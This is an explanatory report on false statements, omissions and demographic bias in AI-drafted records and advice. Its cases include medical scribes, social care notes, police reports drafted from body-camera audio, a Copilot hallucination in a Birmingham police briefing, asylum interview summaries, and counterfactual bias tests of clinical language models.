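The most cited figures come from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (npj Digital Medicine, 2025). All seven authors are affiliated with Tortus AI, which sells an AI scribe. Fifty doctors labelled 12,999 sentences from notes written by language models. They marked about 190 of the sentences (1.47%) as hallucinations, and found that the notes omitted information from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, 44% of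 the hallucinations were major, meaning they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

With hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, a 40-sentence note has about a 45% chance of containing at least one, assuming errors are independent (1 − 0.9853⁴⁰). Major hallucinations occur in about 0.65% of sentences, so the same note has about a 23% chance of containing a major one.

Errors are probably not independent. A misheard drug name may recur in the medication list, the plan and the letter to the patient, and a noisy recording can produce many errors in one note. Fox and colleagues counted 618 errors in 565 notes. If these had fallen at random, about two thirds of the notes would have contained at least one, but only 31.3% did. Double counting explains much of the gap, because several of the checks could report the same error. The team estimates that there were about 265 distinct errors,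 which at random would have affected 37% of notes. So the share of notes with a hallucination is probably somewhat below 45%, and notes that have one are likely to have several.

The 1.47% figure also averages 18 experimental configurations, so it does not describe any one product. The doctors used the transcript as their reference, so a drug name that the speech software had already got wrong would not have counted as an error.

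Fox and colleagues' count has different weaknesses. Fox works for the company Composo, although the study did not test any of the team's own products. The team had one language model search the notes for errors, then told two models from different companies to reject every candidate they reasonably could. A third model settled disagreements. In a blind sample, a doctor on the team confirmed 20 of 21 surviving errors, and an outside clinician confirmed 12 of 12. But the two also judged all 13 rejected candidates they saw to be errors, which suggests that the reported share of notes with an error, 31.3%, is too low. On the other hand, the scribes had no access to a patient record, which would normally supply the patient's name, sex and similar details. If invented identities and dates are excluded, the share falls to 24.8%.

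The standard of review affected the results more than anything else. In a sample of 115 notes, the strict procedure found errors in 28%. The team then told one of the same models to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, and the share rose to 97%. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, notes that such differences help explain why published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%.

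Reported omission rates agree more closely. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a 2024 pilot, 31 physicians assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%, according to Fox and colleagues, whose own figure was 15.4%.

### Comparison with notes written by people

Records written without AI also contain many errors. In a survey by BMG Research for Healthwatch England, about one in four adults had noticed mistakes or missing details in their NHS records, according to Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*. This figure cannot be compared directly with an error rate per note, because a record may cover decades of care and people can only report errors in the parts they have read.

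Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians, and the direct comparisons conflict. In the Veterans Health Administration study, the clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases, including on accuracy and thoroughness. Some of the recordings were difficult. Besides the noise in the back pain visit, two visits involved accents, and in one visit both speakers wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician.

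Foo, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation*, got the opposite result in Australia. Four AI scribes produced notes from four simulated consultations while the GP typed notes as usual. Three other GPs watched the videos and scored every note out of 50 without knowing its source. The GPs' notes averaged 38, and the four scribes' averages ranged from 40 to 45. With only four cases, the overall difference was not statistically significant.

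The American clinicians wrote their notes from a recording, but the Australian GPs had to type theirs while questioning, examining and advising the patient. The GPs' task is closer to ordinary practice. The different tasks may account for much of the difference, although the Australian raters also disagreed widely, with one giving the GPs' notes an average of 27 and another 46.

The Australian GPs' notes also scored second worst for hallucination. The raters marked down anything that the transcript did not support, including a GP's plan for a liver function test when the GP had only told the patient "let's get some blood tests done". The GP knew which tests to order, whereas a scribe writing the same line would have been guessing. Scoring the two alike makes the GPs look less accurate than they were.

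Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe supplier that compared notes for the same consultations and found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians'. The study used a single yes-or-no question per note, so a harmless inference counted as much as a false allergy. None of these three comparisons shows whether an AI draft that a busy doctor has corrected is better or worse than the note the same doctor would have written alone, which is what matters most to a hospital.

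### Time saved

The main argument for scribes is that they give doctors more time with patients. An NHS evaluation covered more than 17,000 patient encounters in hospitals, GP practices, mental health services and ambulance teams. *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story* (Hassey and Gooch, 2026) reports that direct interaction with patients rose by 23.5%, appointments became 8.2% shorter, and clinicians saved two to three minutes per consultation. The cardiology clinic whose scribe wrote "plant care" for pantoprazole still cut its documentation time by about 30% per visit, and noticed more eye contact because the doctor no longer had to type.

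Of the 141 GPs in the 2025 survey who used a scribe, 80% said they spent less time on documentation, 70% found consultations less mentally demanding, and 55% rated the scribe's notes as better than standard ones. Blease and colleagues caution that early adopters may be unusually keen on the technology and may work in practices with better support.

Studies of time saved often provide little evidence about accuracy. Fox and colleagues cite a randomised trial of two scribes, covering 48,349 visits, that surveyed doctors about errors but did not audit the notes. Hassey and Gooch accept the NHS figures but argue that doctors do some of their clinical thinking while writing the note, and that a scribe takes this away. If they are right, doctors may lose a chance to notice mistakes.

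Clinicians could use the time that scribes save to check notes more carefully. A GP who saves two to three minutes on each of 26 consultations saves 52 to 78 minutes a day. Checking each note for one more minute would take 26 of those minutes, leaving a saving of 26 to 52. But services may prefer to book more appointments. Healthwatch England points to a study across nine NHS services in London, which found that scribes allowed services to see more patients.

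## False statements in social care, police and asylum records

The Londoner whose GP file wrongly listed diabetes caught the mistake because a nurse went through his notes with him. A parent under investigation by social services, a suspect or an asylum seeker is less likely to have someone do this. They can usually ask for their files, but few people ask for a document they don't know exists, and officials may withhold parts such as police intelligence or details about relatives.

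Judges and managers also use files like these to justify decisions that people cannot refuse, such as a court order that removes a child, whereas a patient can ignore an unnecessary screening invitation. The judge or manager may have met the person once or never, and has to rely on what others wrote.

Errors can stay on file for decades. English regulations require councils to keep the record of a child in care until 75 years after the child's birth, and each new social worker normally starts by reading what earlier ones wrote. If an AI scribe adds a false remark about a mother's drinking to the note of a home visit, the next assessment may cite the note, and a report to the family court may cite the assessment. By then the council may have deleted the recording. The mother can deny the remark, and data protection law lets her ask for a correction. But a parent who did drink heavily might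 also deny it, so her denial may carry little weight against three documents.

### AI scribes in social work

In *Scribe and prejudice?* (February 2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body concerned with AI and data, studied how social workers use AI scribes. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises people on their rights to care. The Institute found that 85 local authorities use these tools in social care, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from the Christian charity CARE.

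Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* reports that almost all the social workers said the tools had benefits, mainly time saved on paperwork. In *Scribe and prejudice*, an article about the study, Parker (2026), a member of the Institute's staff, suggests that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care. Greenberg's *AI Transcription Tools in Social Care* reports that the benefits were uneven, and the interviewees disagreed about when it was appropriate to use a scribe. For example, a social worker might use one for a routine review but not for a child's first account of abuse.

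The most serious error that CARE describes is a false warning of suicidal ideation, in which the tool attributed thoughts of suicide to someone who had not expressed any. CARE also quotes a reference to "fishfingers or flies or trees", which is obvious nonsense, but a colleague who had not been at the meeting would have no reason to doubt the warning about suicide. Only the false warning is documented, but the fear is that this colleague might arrange an urgent mental health assessment or treat the warning as evidence that a parent could not keep a child safe.

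A social worker can best correct such an error before filing, while they still remember the conversation, but whether they do seems to depend on the individual. The social workers assumed full responsibility for what the tools wrote, whatever their legal liability, but their views of the tools' accuracy and of what human oversight requires "vary significantly", according to the Institute, as quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. Someone who thinks a scribe is nearly always right will probably skim its drafts.

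Councils' own evaluations might not reveal false statements in care records. According to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*, the evaluations concentrated on efficiency and paid less attention to the effect on people receiving care, and the Institute calls the current approach to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch". For example, a council could find that a scribe saves an hour per assessment but miss that one assessment in fifty contains an invented risk. To find such errors, someone would have to compare a sample of filed notes with the recordings, and ideally ask the people concerned whether the notes were right.

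Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* attributes the spread of AI scribes to financial pressure, staff shortages and administrative burdens. The Institute wants councils to define what outcomes they expect when they buy a tool. It also wants clear guidance on using AI in statutory processes and a national centre to gather evidence on AI in public services, according to Social Work Today.

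The 39 interviews can show that a kind of error occurs, but not how often. The interviewees were not a random sample and, like the GPs surveyed about scribes, could only report errors they had noticed. The study did not compare the scribes' notes with notes social workers wrote themselves. The interviews also took place more than a year ago, and newer models make fewer false statements. Interviews with staff also cannot reliably detect patterns such as one model's use of milder language for women's needs in care records. Detecting such patterns requires directly comparing many summaries.

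### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Draft One is the best-known product for drafting police reports. It is made by Axon, an American company that also sells body cameras and Tasers. Techdirt's *Axon's Draft One Is Designed To Defy Transparency* (2025) describes an investigation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. At that time, a language model drafted the report from the recorded speech but not the video, and left bracketed gaps for the officer to fill. The officer edited the draft, signed a statement that they had reviewed it, and pasted the text into the force's own system. The draft disappeared when the officer closed the window.

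A report based on speech can be false even if the transcript is perfect. If an officer shouts "stop resisting" at a man who is lying still, the audio supports the claim that the man resisted. Background sound causes a different error. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) describes a hallucination in Heber City, Utah, where a film playing near the officer led the software to report that the officer had turned into a frog. Dialogue from a crime drama could produce a more believable error.

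A prosecutor may decide whether to charge someone based largely on the report, and a defence lawyer may advise a guilty plea before anyone has watched the footage. The officer may also reread the report months later to prepare for court and remember events as the software described them. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association, describing police reports in general, warned in a California State Senate press release that police narratives too often "become the default truth". The documented error about a frog in Heber City did no known harm, and a wrongful conviction based on an AI draft remains a fear.

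The defence can use the footage to correct a false report if someone has time to watch it, but the footage cannot show whether the officer or the software wrote the false sentence. The source matters because an officer who adds a shove that never happened may be lying, while a software error may recur in other people's cases.

Utah and California have passed laws on police reports drafted with AI. Utah's law took effect on 7 May 2025, according to AGORA's *Utah S.B. 180*. It requires each police force to have a policy on generative AI. Any report written partly or wholly with generative AI must carry a disclaimer, and its author must certify that it is accurate. The opening summary of the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does not mention a requirement to keep the AI draft.

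California's governor signed a stronger law in October 2025. It requires police reports written with AI to disclose that fact and to carry an officer's signature confirming that the facts are true. According to Public.Law's *Penal Code section 13663*, the force must also keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, with an audit trail that includes who used the software. FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* defines the first draft as the initial document "produced solely by artificial intelligence". A defence lawyer who obtains this draft can check whether a disputed detail, such as a shove, was in the text before the officer edited it.

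Under the same law, the draft does not count as the officer's statement, which will probably make it harder for a lawyer to use differences between the draft and the final report to argue that the officer changed their story. Both states also rely on the officer to find the errors. A disclaimer or a stored draft does not mean that anyone has compared the report with the video.

Stanley (2026) writes in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, an American Civil Liberties Union article, that suppliers might also have reasons to distort reports. A company that sells police forces other technology could train its software to leave that technology out of reports or present it favourably. Axon, for example, makes Tasers and has an interest in how reports describe their use. Stanley describes this as a risk created by companies' incentives and does not claim that any company has done it.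 Comparing stored drafts with the footage would be one way to detect such distortion.

### The invented football match in Birmingham

Police can also introduce false statements into their files by using a general AI assistant for research. Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The city's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on crowd safety, relied heavily on West Midlands Police when considering whether away fans could attend.

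The force at first planned to admit the fans, but changed its position after a video call on 1 October with Dutch police, who had dealt with disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Nobody recorded the call. An officer took notes by hand, turned them into an email and then disposed of the notes. On 7 October a commander briefed the group orally. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, later told the home secretary in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) that the official inspection had found this briefing largely accurate.

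The group's chair asked for a clearer rationale, and another commander replied by letter on 10 October. The letter made false claims about Amsterdam, and MPs traced some of its information to an AI search, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). The group decided on 16 October to exclude the fans. After public criticism, it met again on 24 October to consider the question afresh, this time with a written police report. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report, including these five:

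| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi's most recent UK match was against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | They deployed 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
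| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Dutch reports mention one assault on one driver, and damage to other vehicles |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

A member of the force told the inspectors that the West Ham match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". Not all the errors came from software. Craig Guildford, then chief constable, admitted that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption".

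The invented match cannot have caused the original ban, because it appeared in a briefing written on 24 October, after the decision. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) obscures this by saying that the briefing "underpinned the decision" to ban the fans. The letter of 10 October is a more plausible influence, since it reached the chair six days before the decision. Cooke found that officers did not repeat the letter's errors in their oral briefing on 16 October, but that the commanders would have had those errors in mind when they recommended the ban.

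The force also had genuine reasons for concern, including intelligence that some local people planned to "arm themselves" before the match. The fans might have been excluded even if Copilot had not been used. However, false AI output did reach the body making the decision, and the force overstated the danger from Maccabi fans.

Cooke blamed confirmation bias, meaning officers gave too much weight to information that fitted their existing view, and found no evidence that antisemitism played a part. He also found that some material in the 24 October report had not passed through the force's intelligence unit, and that the officer in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing the report. Checking West Ham's results would have revealed the error.

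The false claims kept spreading after the group met. An officer told the inspectors that the force had based its main media messages on the report, and senior officers repeated some of Copilot's claims to MPs on 1 December. Guildford told MPs that day that the reference to the West Ham match came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI, but he corrected this in a letter on 12 January. The committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it. Staff had used Copilot without authorisation and had not told him, but the MPs criticised him for failing to find out.

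Maccabi's fans had no chance to challenge the report before the match. The errors became public because someone leaked the report to *The Sunday Times*, which checked it with the Dutch police and published an article on 23 November, 17 days after the match. The home secretary then declared that she had no confidence in Guildford, and said no home secretary had made such a declaration about a police leader in two decades, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026).

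The IOPC announced in August 2026 that it was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer. In its final report in September, the inspectorate called for strong checks on any intelligence produced with AI, and for members of safety groups to declare when they have used it (Police Professional, *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate*, 2026). The force says it has banned AI for similar intelligence work.

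TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that the IOPC is also investigating a senior Derbyshire detective for allegedly using Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases. If the allegation is true, AI output would have influenced coercive decisions more directly than it did in Birmingham.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office has tested a language model that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots in 2024. Officials who received summaries logged 334 cases, and a comparison group without them logged 95. Those with summaries spent an average of 23 minutes less reviewing each transcript, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes per case instead of 72.

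Technical specialists checked every claim summary before officials could use it. They judged 9% inaccurate or incomplete and removed them from the pilot. The evaluation gives no separate figures for false statements and omissions, and no figure for faults that could have changed a decision.

The Home Office found similar decision quality in both groups and concluded that the tool did not affect it. But the officials never saw the summaries that the specialists had rejected, so the comparison cannot show how faulty summaries affect decisions. The Home Office could keep the specialists' checks in normal use, but the 23 minutes appears to count only the officials' time. A specialist searching 50 pages for omissions could easily spend longer than that on each case.

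Of the 26 officials who answered the survey, 23% (probably six people) were not fully confident in the summaries that passed. References to the transcript were deliberately left out to keep the pilot simple, so an official who doubted a line had to search for the passage. Some said they saved little time as a result. The second tool in the trial, which answers questions about conditions in applicants' home countries, provided references. In that pilot, 79% of those surveyed were confident in its accuracy and 5% were not.

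The government's main safeguard is that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, as a minister told Parliament in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. This works if officials read the transcript closely, but critics worry about how the summary affects that reading. According to a legal opinion described by the immigration law site EIN, the tools "create new text" for the official to consider rather than only indexing existing text.

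A small error could matter because many asylum decisions depend on whether the official believes the applicant. Suppose a woman says in her interview that police held her brother for three days and her for three weeks, and the summary swaps the two. If her written statement also says three weeks, an official who relied on the summary would see a contradiction and might refuse her claim. Her lawyer could point to the transcript on appeal, but only after months of delay, and would have to work out where the mistake came from. SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* reports that the Home Office does not tell applicants when it has used the tools in their cases.

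Specialists caught the documented faulty summaries, and no one appears to have identified an applicant who lost a case because of one. This is only mildly reassuring, because applicants do not know whether a summary of their case exists. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), a paper from a digital rights campaign, calls for published findings with independent review, and for full guidance to caseworkers.

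The same group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that summaries may be less accurate for people whose first language is not English. The evaluation does not break down the 9% by language or nationality. It found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but the pilot was too small to test every group. The Home Office says its equality assessments show that the tools comply with the law, but it refused to give the campaign group Foxglove the assessment for the summary tool, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*.

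## How demographic bias arises and how it is measured

Demographic bias is rarely visible in a single record, so researchers give a model the same case twice, changing the person's sex, race or other group, and compare the outputs. The results depend heavily on the task. Recent models show little racial bias when they rate a patient's pain, for example, but they refer some groups for mental health assessments far more often than others.

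### How bias gets into the output

Models learn from text written by people who hold mistaken beliefs. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) describe a study of white American medical students and junior doctors in which half accepted false claims about how Black and white bodies differ, and that half rated a Black patient's pain lower. *Same child, different risk* reports that four early commercial models repeated debunked medical claims about race.

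A model can also exaggerate real differences between groups. When researchers asked GPT-4 to invent patients for teaching, it overstated known group differences in the prevalence of 89% of the diseases, according to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Study Assesses GPT-4's Potential to Perpetuate Racial, Gender Biases* (2023). One likely reason is that the model tends to choose probable words. If 70% of people with a disease are women, "woman" is the more likely word each time, so the model may write about a woman in nearly every example.

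Bias can also come from the wording of a patient's medical record. If a doctor writes that a patient "is insisting" that his pain is severe, rather than that he "still has severe pain", a model that later processes the note may treat the pain as less credible. US studies have found that clinicians write more sceptically about Black patients, so a model's advice could differ by race even if its input doesn't state the patient's race.

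Speech recognition adds errors before the language model receives any text. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are now old, but some British GPs who used AI scribes in 2025 also reported more errors with patients whose main language was not English, so the problem probably persists. Long pauses also led OpenAI's Whisper to invent more text, and such pauses are common in aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

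Finally, a summary leaves out most of its source, and the model may leave out different details for different groups. It might name a man's illnesses but say only that a woman has "health needs". Both summaries would be accurate, but the man would seem to need more care.

### The counterfactual test

A counterfactual test starts with a set of cases, such as 1,000 descriptions of emergency patients. The tester writes two versions of each that differ only in the patient's demographic group, such as "a 58-year-old man" and "a 58-year-old woman", with matching pronouns. The model answers the same question about both, for example whether to admit the patient. The tester scores each answer (1 for admission, 0 for no admission), subtracts the woman's score from the man's in each pair, and averages the results. If the model admits 500 of the men and 400 of the women, the mean difference is 0.1, or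 ten percentage points.

Some of the difference may be noise, because the same prompt can produce different answers. To measure the noise, the tester runs one version again with nothing changed. Suppose the test had 20 cases, and the model admitted ten of the men and eight of the women. If the model admits eight or twelve men when the men's version is rerun, the gap of two is no evidence of bias. With 1,000 borderline cases, two identical runs would typically differ by about 20 admissions, and a gap of 100 between men and women would be strong evidence of bias.

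Many studies instead report the flip rate, which is the share of cases where the answer changes when the group does. This number is easy to misread. Suppose that all 1,000 cases are equally borderline, and that the model admits a man 50% of the time and a woman 40% of the time. On average, the results would be:

| | Man's version run twice | Man's version, then woman's |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted both times | 250 | 200 |
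| Admitted the first time only | 250 | 300 |
| Admitted the second time only | 250 | 200 |
| Admitted neither time | 250 | 300 |
| Answers that changed | 500 | 500 |
| Difference in total admissions | 0 | 100 |

Changing the patient's sex changes 500 answers, the same number as rerunning the man's version, so the flip rate alone does not reveal the bias. In 300 of those pairs the model admits only the man, and in 200 only the woman, so it admits 100 fewer women than men. An unbiased model would produce such an uneven split less than once in 10,000 tests.

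Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, call the rate of change between identical runs the instability floor. For a yes-or-no decision, they show that:

expected flip rate = average floor of the two versions + δ²

Here δ is the difference in the probability of a yes. In the example, the floors are 0.50 for the man's version and 0.48 for the woman's, which average 0.49, and δ² is 0.1² = 0.01. A ten-point bias therefore adds only one point to the flip rate. A flip rate no higher than the floor is evidence of neither bias nor fairness. The mean difference can also miss bias. If a model admits too few women with chest pain and too many with stomach pain, the two errors can cancel out.

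Bellibatlu and colleagues also measured the floor. They ran 16 invented cases ten times each through a clinical agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and compared every pair of runs on six decisions. The decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, most of them small, the floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither size nor supplier predicted it. Taking the majority of five answers reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's floor by 39%. Turning off random token choice eliminated the floor for three of the four models the team ran on its own computer, but another model, accessed through a commercial service, still gave varying answers. The team did not estimate bias in any model.

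A flip rate published without a floor is therefore hard to interpret. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a race and sex to 150 medical exam questions, and six models changed their answers in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. That rate is within the range Bellibatlu and colleagues found when nothing in the question changed, although they used different models and questions. The added text also gave the patient's age as 45 unless the question opened with an age, so a question about a newborn could also describe a 45-year-old. Some models may have changed their answers because the case no longer made sense.

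### Summaries of care records

The best evidence on summaries comes from *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), which used social workers' descriptions of 617 older people's needs, written for a London council between 2010 and 2020. Rickman made a copy of each description with the sex reversed and kept only the pairs with matching sentence and word counts. Four models summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, dated from 2024, and the other two from 2019.

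Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure. Gemma showed many:

| In Gemma's summaries | About women | About men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |

Overall, Gemma used only about 5% more physical health terms for men, but two summaries of the same record could differ greatly. It described one man as having "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" and the woman with the same record as having "health complications". It described another man as having a "complex medical history" and his female counterpart as a 78-year-old living alone in a town house. It often described women as coping "despite" their impairments.

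Rickman also checked whether the models had invented illnesses for the men. A search for 54 medical terms found only 18 invented mentions in about 1.6 million opportunities, so most of the difference between the men's and women's summaries came from leaving out women's conditions. A reviewer who checked Gemma's summaries only for false statements would have missed nearly all of that difference.

The results are unlikely to be noise, because Rickman corrected for the large number of words tested and found the same pattern in about 400 invented case notes. Rickman also checked the measuring tools and dropped one program for scoring the emotional tone of text because it gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original records.

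Counting words can miss a difference that matters to one person. BART, one of the 2019 models, wrote in one woman's summary that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", but left this out of the man's. A care manager might well act on that sentence. Yet BART used "unwise" only 12 times for women and five times for men, too few for the difference to be statistically significant.

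The study does not show that any woman received less care, because no social worker made a decision from the summaries. Both 2024 models are also small and now dated. Rickman argues that milder wording could lead to less help, which is plausible because councils allocate care by need. The study found no such gender bias in Llama 3, which shows that a council can avoid it by testing models before choosing one.

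### Advice in emergency care

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a much larger test, which covered advice. In the study, published in *Nature Medicine*, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases. Half were real and half synthetic, according to TechTarget. Each case appeared once with no label and once with each of 31 social and demographic labels for traits such as race, income or sexuality. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment.

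The models recommended scans such as CT or MRI more often for patients labelled as high-income, and more often advised no further tests for those labelled as low-income. They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups, and that the patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after statistical correction.

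Omar and colleagues checked for noise by running 100 cases five times and found no significant difference in the overall pattern of answers, as Bellibatlu and colleagues point out. They did not check case by case, so individual answers may still have changed between runs. But random changes would not push nine models in the same direction, so the differences are very probably real.

*New Model, Old Risks* reports a retest with GPT-5 on 500 cases that found no improvement. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening for every patient with certain LGBTQIA+ labels, whereas GPT-4o had recommended it for 41% to 73% of comparable groups. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* also found the problem in OpenEvidence, a product that doctors use to answer clinical questions from medical literature. In a test on 100 cases with 20 labels, its advice on urgency, tests and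 treatment was consistent, but its advice on mental health screening varied sharply.

Bias may be worse where clinical rules are vaguer. Emergency triage has standard scales, but whether someone with a broken wrist needs a mental health assessment is largely a matter of judgement. A small study of psychiatric care is consistent with this. *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) tested four models on ten cases, with the patient's race omitted, implied or stated. According to TechTarget, the diagnoses were fairly consistent, but the models often proposed different treatment when the case implied or stated that the patient was Black.

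### Advice on pain

In November 2026, Young and Matthews found almost no demographic bias in language models' decisions about pain management. They tested 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, in 24 configurations that differed in settings such as whether the model reasoned before answering. They wrote six cases and took 50 from an existing set written by a clinician. Each patient was Black, white, Hispanic or Asian and a man or a woman. Some prompts stated this and others implied it with a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to recommend an opioid, and the researchers compared the results for each group with those for white men.

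None of the 1,386 differences remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. For pain ratings, the data also rule out an average difference of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons on the clinician's cases. The evidence on opioids is weaker. In nine of the 238 comparisons, the data could not rule out a difference of ten percentage points in how often the model offered the drug, and for the first four models tested on the six home-made cases, gaps of about 20 points remained possible.

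Within single models, six differences remained significant after a less strict correction, and all favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men about ten percentage points more often than to white men when it reasoned before answering. Young and Matthews suggest, but did not test, that developers train models to respond carefully when a prompt mentions race.

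The choice of model affected the recommendations far more than the patient's race or sex did. When the clinician's cases described a white male patient, Google's Gemma 3 recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of responses and Meta's Llama 3.2 did so in 93%. A compressed copy of Gemma 3 on the researchers' own computer recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points less often than the full version from a commercial service. A hospital that moved a fair model to cheaper hardware could therefore change its patients' treatment without introducing any demographic bias.

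The study also shows how a poor test can create or hide bias. In the home-made cases, the earlier Gemma configuration rated nearly every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's. Most of this difference came from Greg Baker, one of the two white male names. Pain ratings for the other, Todd Walsh, were about the same as for everyone else, so a test with Greg Baker as the only white male name could have reported a racial difference. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain score, and the models repeated it in 61% to 100% of responses, so the test could hardly detect bias.

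Other studies have found bias in pain advice. GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated groups differently on the same clinician's cases, and *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports that a version of Qwen suggested lower pain medication needs for women. Differences in model version and task may explain the conflicting results. Older reviews also found bias more often. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reports that 15 of 16 studies of gender bias found it. That share includes studies of early models, and studies that find bias may be easier to publish.

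### Stigmatising language in the record

Swapping a demographic label cannot detect bias that comes from the wording of a note, because both versions contain the same wording. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the clinical measurements fixed and changed the tone. They wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then inserted up to 21 phrases that doubted, blamed or demeaned the patient. For example, "Still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'". Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose among four treatment plans, which the researchers scored from 0 (most dismissive) to 100 (most comprehensive).

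All nine models tended to choose less intensive care when given the stigmatising notes. One sentence was enough to shift the scores, and more sentences shifted them further. Phrases expressing doubt about the patient had the largest effect on treatment. Changing the patients' names, ages, sexes and races had far less effect than changing the wording. Huang and colleagues turned off random token choice but did not report how much the scores varied when the same prompt was rerun. However, random variation could not easily explain why the scores fell steadily as the number of phrases rose.

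Some of the paired phrases differ in content as well as tone. "Sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" became "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early", which describes a more serious problem. A doctor might reasonably prescribe differently after reading the second phrase, so part of the measured effect may be a sensible response to new information. This objection does not apply to the phrase about "insisting", where the facts are the same.

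When the researchers had the most affected models reason at length before choosing, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Asking a model to first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well, apparently because models often fail to recognise the stigmatising phrases. When tools summarise old records, one doctor's sceptical remark may therefore influence advice for years.

### Whether test cases predict real use

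Test cases are usually short and tidy, unlike real records. Young and Matthews asked for brief answers in a fixed format, and they acknowledge that free text might reveal bias that this format suppresses. In practice, a model may also infer a patient's background from dialect or an address, which their test did not cover.

Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, gave seven models 240 cases, first in tidy form and then, to make them more realistic, with changes such as irrelevant detail, emotional language or contradictions. The models performed similarly on the tidy cases but very differently on the altered ones. On a separate measure of consistency between demographic groups, where 1 is perfect, scores ranged from 0.675 to 0.900. A version of Qwen with extra training on medical text scored lowest,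 so a specialist medical model is not necessarily fairer. A compressed Qwen model rarely changed its answers under pressure but picked out very little of the relevant information, so stability can also mislead.

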